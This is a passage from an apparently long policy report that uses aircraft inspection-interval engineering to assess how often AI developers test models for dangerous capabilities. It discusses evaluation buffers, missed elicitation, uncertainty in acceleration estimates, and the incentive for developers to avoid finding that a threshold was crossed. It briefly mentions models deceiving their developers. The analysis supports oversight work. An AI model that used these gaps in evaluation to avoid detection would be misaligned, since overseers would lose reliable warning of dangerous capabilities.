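METR then reviewed the argument with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

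The two versions of Anthropic's report differed in emphasis. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and said it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

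On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of the METR staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. Anthropic's benchmark index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

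An indicator with that much uncertainty can't reliably show whether Anthropic's acceleration has reached a factor of two. The brake example suggests acting early, but an airline can remove a brake at 5% instead of 2% only because its gauge is precise enough to distinguish them. Since the highest estimate is about 1.5 times the main one, Anthropic would have to respond at a reading of about 1.3 to be reasonably sure of catching a true doubling. If the errors run as far in the other direction, a reading of 1.3 could also mean no acceleration.

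The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public releases could argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The baseline is also uncertain, because a slow period before late 2025 would make the later increase look larger.

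METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the increase and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Personal speed is a poor measure of the company's speed because a researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait weeks for a training run.

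Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company, a reviewer and a commentator looked at closely related evidence and reached three different answers, even though the threshold includes a number.

None of this means that the models were about to cause a catastrophe, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to leave a safety buffer. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a similar arrangement, with a doubling of software progress as the warning and a threefold increase as the danger level. It also notes that a sudden acceleration would leave little time between the two. Taking 113 days to determine whether a model has crossed the warning threshold uses up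 some of that time.

### Whether an indicator could replace a scheduled test

None of these indicators would earn maintenance credit under the FAA's criteria. Most lack a predetermined alert level. Magic had one, but its coding score covers only part of the danger. Anthropic's research threshold comes closest because it is numerical and has had serious outside scrutiny, but the measurement is too uncertain to show reliably whether a model has crossed it.

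The indicators also have no settled procedure for missing data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR accepted, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but it thought the survey was not very informative and asked for indicators that would change earlier. In aircraft maintenance, a mechanic can do the manual check when data are missing, and the FAA's procedure exists to prevent the gap from being counted as a healthy reading.

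No authority has to approve the indicators before developers rely on them. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could refuse individual requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep competitors from learning details that could speed them up. That may be a good reason to withhold the data from the public, but it does not justify withholding them from a regulator. Airlines have to make the data behind an airworthiness decision available to both the FAA and accident investigators.

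The hardest requirement would be showing that an indicator rarely misses. A developer could check whether the indicator had risen in its past models each time before a full evaluation found a dangerous ability. Even if the indicator had worked in all 12 of 12 such cases, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about 22%. Engine makers can learn from thousands of engines that wear in similar ways, while each new AI model may differ from the last in how it was trained and what it does well.

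These objections apply to using an indicator to delay a test. Using one to bring a test forward is much easier to justify, because a false alarm only takes up some of the evaluators' time, and the scheduled test still takes place if the indicator misses a change. Even a vague trigger such as "significantly more capable" is useful for this purpose. When Microsoft dropped its scheduled deeper assessment in February 2026, it took the riskier course, in effect claiming maintenance credit for an indicator with no published alert level or miss rate.

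## How the length of an interval is calculated

A scheduled inspection catches a fault in time only if it takes place after the fault becomes detectable and before the fault becomes dangerous. The time between those points is the warning period, which maintenance texts call the P–F interval. The inspection interval has to be shorter than the warning period, and engineers make it much shorter because inspectors miss faults and calculations of how fast a fault grows can be wrong.

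Engineers can use physical measurements to calculate the warning period for cracks in an aircraft's structure. The calculation is part of damage tolerance, the practice of designing and inspecting a structure so that someone finds a crack before it becomes dangerous.

### From a detectable crack to a critical one

The FAA's *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2011), guidance for aircraft types with known cracking problems, starts the calculation with the smallest crack that an average inspector can find reliably and repeatedly. That size depends on the instrument and on working conditions, such as whether paint or sealant covers the area or the mechanic has to remove fasteners to reach it. The FAA may reject a published detection rate if inspectors are unlikely to have the lighting, cleanliness or equipment on which it was based.

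The analyst then calculates the critical crack size, at which the structure's strength falls to the minimum the rules require. For most airliner structure, that minimum is roughly the strength needed to carry the highest load expected in service. A part with a crack of this size would probably survive an ordinary flight, but it would have no spare strength in the worst expected gust.

The last step is to calculate how many flights the crack takes to grow from the first size to the second, and divide by a safety factor:

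inspection interval = flights from detectable to critical size ÷ safety factor

The FAA's minimum factor is normally two, and three is also a common choice.

Suppose inspectors can reliably find a 2 mm crack, the critical size is 32 mm, and the crack doubles in length every 3,000 flights. It has to double four times to reach the critical size, so the warning period is 12,000 flights. Dividing by a safety factor of three gives an interval of 4,000 flights.

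If a better instrument let inspectors find a 1 mm crack, the warning period would include one more doubling in crack size, and the interval would rise only to 5,000 flights. If the crack grew twice as fast, the interval would fall by half. An error in the growth rate therefore changes the interval more than an error of the same proportion in either crack size.

### How fast the crack grows

Steady doubling is a simplification. Engineers usually start from the Paris law, which the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues developed in the early 1960s:

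d*a*/d*N* = *C* × (Δ*K*)^*m*

Here *a* is the crack length and *N* is the number of load cycles, so the left side is the growth per cycle. Researchers find the constants *C* and *m* by growing cracks in samples of the metal. Δ*K* measures how much the stress at the crack tip varies during a cycle:

Δ*K* = *Y* × Δ*σ* × √(π*a*)

Δ*σ* is the change in stress across the part, and *Y* corrects for the shape of the part and the crack. Because the formula includes the crack's length, *a*, a longer crack grows faster under the same load.

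If *m* is 2 and *Y* stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to the crack's length, so each doubling takes the same number of flights, as in the example. For aluminium alloys *m* is usually nearer 3 or 4, so each doubling takes fewer flights than the last. With *m* at 3, a crack that takes 3,000 flights to grow from 2 to 4 mm needs about 2,120, 1,500 and 1,060 flights for the next three doublings. The warning period is then about 7,700 flights instead of 12,000, and an airline that kept the 4,000-flight interval could be sure of only one inspection within it.

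The warning period also depends on stress. If *m* is 3 and a part carries 10% more stress than the analyst assumed, cracks grow 33% faster and the warning period is a quarter shorter.

Neighbouring cracks can also make each other grow faster, as they did in the Aloha fuselage. If a second crack doubled the growth rate once the first reached 8 mm, the warning period in the original example would fall to 9,000 flights. The FAA asked industry for advice on this because an analysis that assumes a single crack may produce too long an interval. In the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group* (2023), the manufacturers and airlines involved agreed that the guidance should mention and define crack interaction. Four airlines also wanted illustrated examples of where it happens, but the other eight voting members thought that would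 be too prescriptive.

The safety factor has to allow for errors of this kind. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a design handbook, explains that a structure must withstand use for longer than the planned interval because analysis and laboratory tests may miss some of what happens in service.

### The chance of missing the crack

The safety factor also gives inspectors more than one chance to find a crack. Suppose each inspection has a 90% chance of finding any crack of at least 2 mm. In the worst case, the crack reaches 2 mm just after an inspection. The next three inspections come 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 flights later, when the crack is about 5, 13 and 32 mm long. The crack reaches the critical size just as the third inspection is due, so the airline can count on only the first two. The chance that both miss the crack is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

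If the crack becomes detectable at any other point between inspections, all three inspections fall within the warning period, and the chance of missing the crack is 0.1%. The table shows the same calculation for other safety factors.

| Safety factor | Interval in flights | Inspections certain to be in time | Chance of missing the crack in the worst case | Chance of missing it otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
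| 2 | 6,000 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The FAA says a factor of two provides at least two opportunities to find the crack. This is a slight overstatement, because in the worst case the crack is already critical at the second opportunity.

These percentages are too high in one respect, because a 13 mm crack is easier to find than a 2 mm one, but too low in another, because they treat inspections as independent. Suppose sealant hides the crack from the instrument on one aircraft in 20. Mechanics would then miss at least 5% of cracks, however often they repeated the inspection. A shorter interval would hardly help, so the airline would need a different inspection method.

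A backup part can lengthen the interval. If the first part takes 12,000 flights to go from a detectable crack to failure, and a second part can then carry the load for another 6,000, the FAA's method divides the combined 18,000 flights by the safety factor. With a factor of three, the interval becomes 6,000 flights. But the second part ages too, so the number of flights it can add falls as the aircraft gets older. The FAA therefore limits how long such an interval remains valid.

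### Why the first inspection can come later

The US aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.571 requires manufacturers to evaluate the damage tolerance of an airliner's structure. This evaluation determines when the first inspection is due and how often to repeat it. If manufacturers can show that the evaluation is impractical for a part, they may instead set an age at which operators must retire that part.

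After any inspection, the analyst has to assume that the inspector left behind a crack just too small to find. In the example, the next warning period therefore starts at 2 mm. A new part should have only a much smaller flaw, so its first inspection can come later. If the largest likely flaw is 0.25 mm, it has to double seven times to reach 32 mm, which takes 21,000 flights. With a safety factor of three, the first inspection is due at 7,000 flights, and repeat inspections are due every 4,000 flights after that.

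The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), the rule that added this requirement, calls the starting defect a "rogue flaw", meaning a manufacturing defect that quality control would probably miss. The FAA first proposed assuming one everywhere, but many commenters objected that this would bring forward detailed inspections across the whole aircraft, at great cost and for little gain in safety. The final rule requires this assumption for parts with no backup and for parts with a backup where the first failure might go unnoticed until the rest failed. The text in LegalFix's *Section 25.571* calls for an initial flaw of the "maximum probable size" from manufacturing or damage in service, and EASA's *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* has nearly the same wording.

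For other structure, manufacturers can use fatigue tests and service experience, which may allow a much later first inspection. If tests suggest that cracks usually appear after 60,000 flights, dividing by three puts the first inspection at 20,000, five times the repeat interval. Cracks found in service override this calculation. If operators have found them at 5,000 hours, for example, the FAA expects the first inspection well before then.

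### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy included both a warning period and an interval. Anthropic designed its evaluations to trigger before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. It tested at every fourfold increase so that training could safely continue during the evaluations. Anthropic didn't say it derived these numbers from a safety factor. The calculations below, which apply the aircraft method to these numbers, are this report's own.

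Because effective compute grows by multiplication, the comparison needs a logarithmic scale:

share of the buffer between tests = ln 4 ÷ ln 6 = 77%

That is a safety factor of about 1.3, compared with the FAA's minimum of two. For a factor of two, Anthropic would have had to test at every 2.4-fold increase (the square root of six), and for a factor of three, at every 1.8-fold increase (the cube root of six).

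The next table converts these spacings into months. It again uses the illustrative growth rates from Anthropic, ninefold and 81-fold a year.

| Increase in effective compute | Safety factor against a sixfold buffer | Tests certain to be in time | Months at 9-fold a year | Months at 81-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6-fold (the whole buffer) | 1 | 0 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 4-fold (the 2023 interval) | 1.3 | 1 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
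| 2.4-fold | 2 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1.8-fold | 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the evaluation. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled, and a further 1.5-fold increase would bring it to the dangerous level. That increase takes 2.2 months at ninefold annual growth and 1.1 months at 81-fold growth. If the test misses the capability, the next one comes at 16 times the starting compute, well past the dangerous level at six times. With only one test before that level, a test that catches 90% of dangerous capabilities would leave a 10% chance of a miss. Anthropic suggested testing more dangerous models at every doubling, which would guarantee a second test before the dangerous level.

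Evaluators have even less time during a single training run. The 90-day run described earlier, which passed the fourfold mark on day 40, would pass the sixfold mark on day 60. The evaluators would have 20 days to finish their work, unless the company paused the run.

The policy's calendar limit made up for some of this. At ninefold growth, at least three of the three-monthly tests would fall within a sixfold buffer, provided they covered the newest model. At 81-fold growth, only one was certain to. With six months between tests, one is certain at ninefold growth and none at 81-fold, where the company would depend entirely on the compute trigger. The longer period may make each test better, but no test can help if it happens after the model has passed the threshold.

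### Measuring a distance in capability

All of this assumes that the buffer was sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

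To establish a sixfold buffer, a developer has to find the test score of a model that would become dangerous with six times the effective compute. An engineer can find the corresponding point for a crack by loading a sample until it breaks, but a developer would have to train a series of models up to and beyond the dangerous level, which the policy is meant to prevent. The developer can practise the measurement on harmless abilities, or look back after a model has crossed a threshold, but neither shows how far away the next threshold is.

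The detectable size is uncertain too. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, such an omission could hide an ability as sealant hides a crack, because evaluators who repeated the test in the same way would probably miss it again.

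Later improvements in elicitation also use up the buffer. A single technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute, like many of those Davidson and his colleagues surveyed, takes up 90% of a sixfold buffer on a logarithmic scale. If someone discovered it the day after a test, the model could be close to the threshold with no further training.

### Forecasting error and sudden jumps

Researchers have since become better at predicting some abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine studied tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. They found that fine-tuning makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used this to predict when it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases their predictions were correct for models trained with up to four times as much compute. That would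 cover Anthropic's interval but not its whole buffer, and the tasks were ordinary academic benchmarks.

Other work suggests that such successes don't generalise well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that a model's score on a task closely followed a simple trend as its general prediction error fell in only 39% of cases. A developer who fits such a trend to small models can't assume that it will hold for the next large one.

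Forecasts of broad skills have been more accurate. In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best AI agents would solve 87% of a well-known set of software problems by the start of 2026. The best published score by then was about 81%. An error of six points over most of a year is respectable, and overestimating capability is the more cautious error for safety planning. But the score averages hundreds of problems, so it changes more smoothly than one specialised ability, such as planning the production of a pathogen.

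Even a smooth trend can speed up. METR reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that the doubling time for the most recent models might be nearer four months. If a developer sets its warning at one-eighth of the task length it considers dangerous, the length must double three times after the warning to reach that level, which would take 21 months at the older rate and 12 at the newer one.

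The size of a speed-up is also hard to estimate, as the disagreement over Anthropic's research threshold showed. Suppose a developer knows only that progress is between 1.3 and three times as fast as before. If the earlier rate was ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last 7.5 months at the low end and 3.3 months at the high end. An aircraft analyst with the same uncertainty would know a crack's growth rate only to within a factor of more than two, so the error could use up a safety factor of two.

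Sudden jumps are harder to allow for. Some happen because a task has many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Evaluators who scored each step would see the improvement before the jump in completed tasks, which is a good reason to test the parts of a dangerous task separately. Seeing the jump in advance doesn't make it harmless, since an attacker also cares whether the whole task succeeds.

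Scoring each step gives less warning when the developer changes the training method. The brief fine-tuning in the *s1* experiment nearly doubled a model's mathematics score but would have added very little to a raw count of training compute. In an aircraft, this would be like a crack growing from 5 to 20 mm in one flight. Any inspection interval based on steady growth would be too long to catch it.

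### Time to respond

When a mechanic finds a dangerous crack, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone repairs it. The crack stops growing during the repair, so the repair time doesn't use up any of the warning period. Similarly, Anthropic originally planned to pause training and analyse the risk if an evaluation triggered and the required protections were not in place. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would not resume until the protections were ready.

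Anthropic no longer promises to do this regardless of what its competitors do. Its 2026 policy commits it to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and it says it would strongly consider a pause in others. If a company may keep going, the warning period has to cover the time it needs to respond:

time available between tests = (warning period − time to test and install safeguards) ÷ number of tests wanted

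Installing safeguards can take longer than testing. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, it was already preparing the protections it called ASL-3, for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. When it updated the policy in October 2024, it was still building several of them, including classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 20 months after the first policy and seven months after the update. It might have moved faster if a model had already triggered the evaluation.

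Suppose a future set of safeguards also takes seven months, and the tests take one. At ninefold annual growth, a 9.8-month buffer leaves 1.8 months between tests, even if the company wants to be certain of only one test within the buffer. At 81-fold growth, the 4.9-month buffer runs out before the safeguards are ready, however often the company tests. To keep testing at every fourfold increase and still have eight months for the tests and safeguards, the company would need a buffer of about 17-fold at the slower rate and 75-fold at the faster one.

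A buffer that large would require forecasting much further than the fourfold range in which Snell and his colleagues had some success. It is more practical to build the safeguards before an evaluation shows they are needed, so that the company only has to switch them on. That works for protections the company already knows how to build. But for AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends security that could probably withstand even well-resourced attackers, and its own plan includes "moonshot" research projects into how to achieve unprecedented levels of security. Nobody knows how long those projects will take, so there is no response time to put into the formula.

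## How intervals are revised and when inspection comes early

Manufacturers calculate the first intervals for a new aircraft from estimates of how its parts will wear, and some of those estimates turn out to be wrong. Lengthening an interval usually takes years of inspection results, but an authority can shorten one within days, often because something has broken.

### Earning a longer interval

To change an interval in a Maintenance Review Board Report, the manufacturer collects findings from airlines around the world. EASA's guidance (2022) requires a sample that includes older and newer aircraft and represents the conditions they fly in. The manufacturer records how often mechanics did each task, at what interval and what they found, and inspections that found nothing also count as evidence.

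The manufacturer has to justify the change to each task's interval at a 95% confidence level, unless the authorities allow an exception. Suppose an interval is acceptable if fewer than 5% of inspections find a defect. If the inspections are a random sample, 59 in a row with no defects are enough for 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer would need 299 in a row.

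Engineers also consider how serious the findings were and whether modifications to the aircraft might explain them. The interval for a task meant to detect deterioration should stay below the shortest likely warning period, even when the statistics are good. The working group then recommends lengthening, shortening or keeping the interval. EASA's guidance also calls for a review of the whole report, preferably every year, covering matters such as corrosion findings and changes in how airlines use the aircraft.

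According to the FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018), an airline can also change many intervals without asking the FAA first if it has an accepted reliability programme, which sets out how it collects and analyses maintenance data. The FAA can review the changes afterwards. The airline can't use the programme to extend either the deadlines in airworthiness directives or the airworthiness limitations, which include inspections based on damage-tolerance calculations.

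The sample has to include aircraft with unusual histories. The FAA suggests combining a random selection with the aircraft that have flown the most and the least, and accounting for long periods in storage. The busiest aircraft are likely to show wear from use first, while a little-used one may have corrosion that the others haven't developed yet.

Inspections done well before the deadline can't justify a longer interval. The FAA measures how much of the permitted interval had passed:

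task yield = actual interval ÷ permitted interval

The average yield in the data, meaning the share of the scheduled interval that had passed at inspection, should be at least 90%, and no single inspection should be below 80%. For a check due every 7,500 hours, that means an average of at least 6,750 hours and none below 6,000. Mechanics who find nothing wrong with a part at 5,000 hours haven't learned what it would look like at 7,500. The airline still has to consider any defect they find at 5,000 hours, because the existing interval may already be too long.

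Nigeria's aviation authority (NCAA) is stricter about timing but accepts a smaller sample. For operators without a full reliability programme, its *Maintenance Time Limitations Section Partial Reliability Programme or No Reliability Programme* (2023) calls for evidence from items that have run to within 5% of the current limit before an interval is extended. For an airframe, one such aircraft can be enough. If the evidence suggests that a longer interval would make the aircraft less reliable, the operator has to keep the current one.

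For aircraft systems and engines, the FAA calls a scheduled task "effective and optimized" when mechanics find many defects during the work and few faults occur in service. If defects and faults are both rare, the task works but the airline may be doing it too often. This reasoning is less useful for backup systems, whose failures don't show up in ordinary flying. The FAA also never considers any level of failures that directly affect safety to be acceptable.

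Airlines have an incentive to extend intervals because each extension saves money. The FAA therefore requires an airline that uses the manufacturer's revisions as evidence to review all of them by the same criteria, including those that add work, and not just those that lengthen intervals or delete tasks. The airline can adopt a longer interval as soon as its own managers approve it. If an interval needs to be shortened, the airline decides, based on how urgent the problem is, whether to make the change at once, phase it in or wait for the next scheduled inspection.

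### Ten hours to reach a mechanic

In the United States, aircraft that carry passengers for hire or that flying instructors provide for paid lessons need an inspection every 100 hours. A pilot may exceed this limit by up to ten hours, but only to reach a place where a mechanic can do the inspection.

When an inspection is done late, the extra time comes off the next interval. If an inspection is due at 1,100 hours and takes place at 1,107, the next is due at 1,200, not 1,207. Without this deduction, an owner who always used the full 10-hour allowance would inspect every 110 hours instead of every 100.

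Airlines can also get permission for short extensions of some routine tasks when they have a scheduling problem, such as a delayed part or a full hangar. These extensions are not evidence that the normal interval should be longer.

### The fan blades on Southwest flights 3472 and 1380

On 27 August 2016, a fan blade broke in the left engine of Southwest Airlines flight 3472, a Boeing 737-700 flying from New Orleans to Orlando. Debris punctured the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure, but the pilots landed safely in Pensacola. The blade had flown about 38,000 cycles. A fatigue crack had grown in its root, where it fits into the hub of the CFM56-7B engine.

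The engine's manufacturer, CFM International, introduced better crack tests, including an ultrasonic inspection for blades in service. In August 2017 the FAA proposed requiring that inspection for certain blades. It was still working on the final order on 17 April 2018, when a blade broke on Southwest flight 1380. Part of the engine's cover hit the aircraft near a window. The window broke, and a passenger died.

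Three days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that gave airlines 20 days to inspect the blades on engines with more than 30,000 cycles. In May it extended the requirement to younger blades, which had to be inspected by 20,000 cycles and every 3,000 cycles after that. Blades already past 20,000 cycles had a grace period. Later that year the FAA shortened the repeat interval to 1,600 cycles.

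The blade from flight 1380 had flown 32,636 cycles, 10,712 of them since its last overhaul, when workers checked it for cracks with a fluorescent dye. The NTSB concluded that the crack was probably undetectable by that method at the time, and that later visual checks probably couldn't have found it either. Ultrasonic inspections every 3,000 cycles would have given mechanics three chances to find the crack after the overhaul, and inspections every 1,600 cycles would have given them six. The improvement therefore came from both a shorter interval and a better test, since more frequent visual checks would probably not have found the crack.

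The FAA's sequence of orders also shows how an authority sets priorities when it can't inspect every part immediately. The FAA started with the most-used engines, where cracks had had the most time to grow, and dealt with the rest of the fleet once airlines had the equipment and people. But it had known about the problem for nearly 20 months before the fatal accident, and its proposed directive had been pending for almost eight of those months.

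### The MD-11 engine mount

On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, a Boeing MD-11 cargo aircraft, lost its left engine just after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The pylon, which connects the engine to the wing, came off with it. The aircraft crashed into buildings beyond the runway, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

No inspection of the pylon's rear mount was overdue when the UPS aircraft crashed. The aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, and the special detailed inspection of the lugs that held the rear of the pylon to the wing was due at 29,200. At its average rate over 34 years, the aircraft would have reached that count in another 13 years. UPS also inspected the mount visually every 72 months and had last done so in October 2021, four years before the crash.

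The NTSB later focused on a bearing inside the lugs. Its January 2026 *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that the bearing's outer ring, called the race, had broken in two. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove on the ring's inner surface. They covered about 75% of the fracture surface, and the rest had broken from overload.

Boeing had written to operators about this part in 2011, after four races had failed on three other aircraft. It had concluded that such a failure would not make the aircraft unsafe. It recommended checking whether the race was sticking out beyond the lugs during visual inspections, normally done every 60 months. UPS's interval was 72 months, but even a 60-month interval would not have led to another inspection before the crash.

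The visual check could reveal a race that had broken and moved out of place, but not a crack still growing inside the bearing. Inspectors therefore had only the time between the race breaking and the surrounding lugs failing to catch the problem. A 60-month interval made sense only if the lugs would last much longer than 60 months after the break. If engineers had calculated the 29,200-cycle limit for lugs with an intact bearing, that limit would also have become unreliable once the race broke.

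Boeing had an early sign that a broken bearing race could affect the lugs. Aviation Week's *UPS accident probe finds trail missed clues* dates the first known report of a failed bearing to 23 years before the crash. One lug on the aircraft in that report had bent, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between the tops of the two lugs. Aviation Week describes the broken lugs from flight 2976 as proof that Boeing's analysis was wrong.

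Boeing's service letter recommended a new bearing without the groove when an operator had to replace one, but operators could still fit the old design. Unlike an airworthiness directive, a service letter is only advice. After the crash, the FAA grounded the MD-11 and the related DC-10 and MD-10, and the inspections that followed found more bearing problems, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. UPS found irregularities on three of its 26 other MD-11s (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*). The fleet, which UPS has since retired, had been flying on an approved maintenance schedule.

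At a two-day hearing in May, investigators described cracking that began in the bearing race and spread to the structure around it. The NTSB had not yet given a probable cause, and its chair closed the hearing by saying that the board would consider the new evidence in its final report (NTSB, 2026).

The FAA's guidance on reliability programmes warns against relying on the failure rate alone, because events with safety implications need investigation however few there are. Four failures in a large number of flights may look like a low rate, but for the MD-11 the most useful question was what would have happened to the lugs if nobody had noticed the broken race for several years.

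### Hard landings and lightning strikes

Some events require an inspection regardless of the schedule. One hard landing can damage an aircraft more than thousands of normal ones. US rules require airliners to be designed for touching down at maximum landing weight while descending at ten feet per second. If the pilots report a hard landing, or the recorded data show that the aircraft exceeded the manufacturer's limits, mechanics have to inspect it before it flies again.

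Inspectors usually work in stages. They first look for visible signs such as damaged tyres, leaking fluid, wrinkled skin and distortion around the landing gear and engine mounts. If they find any, they open up more of the structure and measure parts that may have bent. If they find none, the aircraft can normally return to service without the longer inspection.

Lightning strikes the average airliner about once a year. The current often enters at one extremity, such as the nose or a wingtip, and leaves at another. Because the aircraft is moving, the lightning can leave a line of small burns along the fuselage. After a strike, mechanics look for the entry and exit points, then check nearby wiring, electrical connections and any composite panels, where the layers may have separated beneath undamaged paint. They also test the radios and navigation equipment.

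Neither inspection replaces the next scheduled one, since mechanics look only for damage the event could have caused. Both depend on someone noticing the event. A crew may not realise that lightning has struck, or may think a hard landing was within limits. Recorded data help identify hard landings, and scheduled inspections give mechanics another chance to find damage that nobody reported.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

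In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, an overrun of about 3%. It doubled the interval, whereas a rule like the one for the 100-hour inspection would have allowed it up to nine extra days and shortened the next interval by the number of days it used.

Anthropic said it changed the schedule to avoid rushed elicitation and because the old policy had defined the interval ambiguously. According to its changelog, the three-month schedule had also taken time away from more comprehensive tests and better methods. These are good reasons to change a schedule, especially since some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

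The number of rounds of testing matters less than whether they miss different things. Suppose a rushed round has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous capability. Two independent rushed rounds would find it 84% of the time, so one careful round would have to exceed 84% to justify the longer interval. But if both rushed rounds leave out the same technique, the second may add almost nothing, and a careful round with an 80% chance of finding the capability would be the better choice.

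An aviation authority would still have asked for evidence that a model's risks would stay acceptable for six months between tests. Anthropic showed only that three months was too short for good testing. A clean result after three months is like an inspection at 50% of the proposed interval, well below the 80% minimum that the FAA applies to the current interval. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer because it thought the science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It therefore lengthened the interval while admitting that it couldn't measure the warning period.

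Anthropic might instead have gained the extra time by keeping a short test every three months and doing a comprehensive one every six, as airlines pair short A checks with comprehensive C checks. More staff would also have helped, although few people had the necessary expertise.

The 2024 revision also replaced predefined evaluations with a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. One objection at the time was that this left too much to the judgement of executives who wanted to release models. The new process required a written case before executives could decide that a model was safe enough, so they couldn't simply overrule a failed test. But outsiders had less to check the decision against.

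### From compute multiples to reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, replacing the fourfold compute trigger with periodic Risk Reports. The policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if it alone paused to build safeguards, competitors with weaker protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a second reason. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to decide that it hadn't. Its reports may be more candid if they don't automatically lead to a pause.

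Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They welcome the coverage of models used only inside Anthropic and think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also warn that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that other developers may weaken their policies without becoming more transparent. Removing the consequence addresses a real incentive problem but has significant drawbacks. Aviation deals with a similar conflict by giving a regulator the power to ground aircraft.

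Google DeepMind had dropped its sixfold compute trigger a year earlier. The February 2025 version of its framework said the company would evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with models that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The announcement focused on security and the risk of models deceiving their developers, and did not explain why the company had removed the numbers.

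That version also defined an alert threshold as a warning that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next evaluation. A buffer should depend on the interval in this way, but nobody outside the company can check whether it is large enough without knowing when the next evaluation will be. Google DeepMind said it could test more often or change the alert threshold if progress sped up.

The table compares these changes with those at OpenAI and Microsoft.

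| Change | Earlier rule | New rule | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold compute or three months | Fourfold compute or six months | Frequent tests took time from thorough ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Sixfold compute and three months of fine-tuning progress | Regular tests, and tests of exceptional new models | None in the announcement |
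| OpenAI, April 2025 | Twofold compute | Tests of every frontier release and some other systems | Advances in reasoning were producing better models more often |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fourfold compute or six months | Risk Reports every three to six months, and updates | One company can't control industry-wide risk alone |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Deeper assessment every six months | Deeper assessment after a material change | Matching emerging industry standards |

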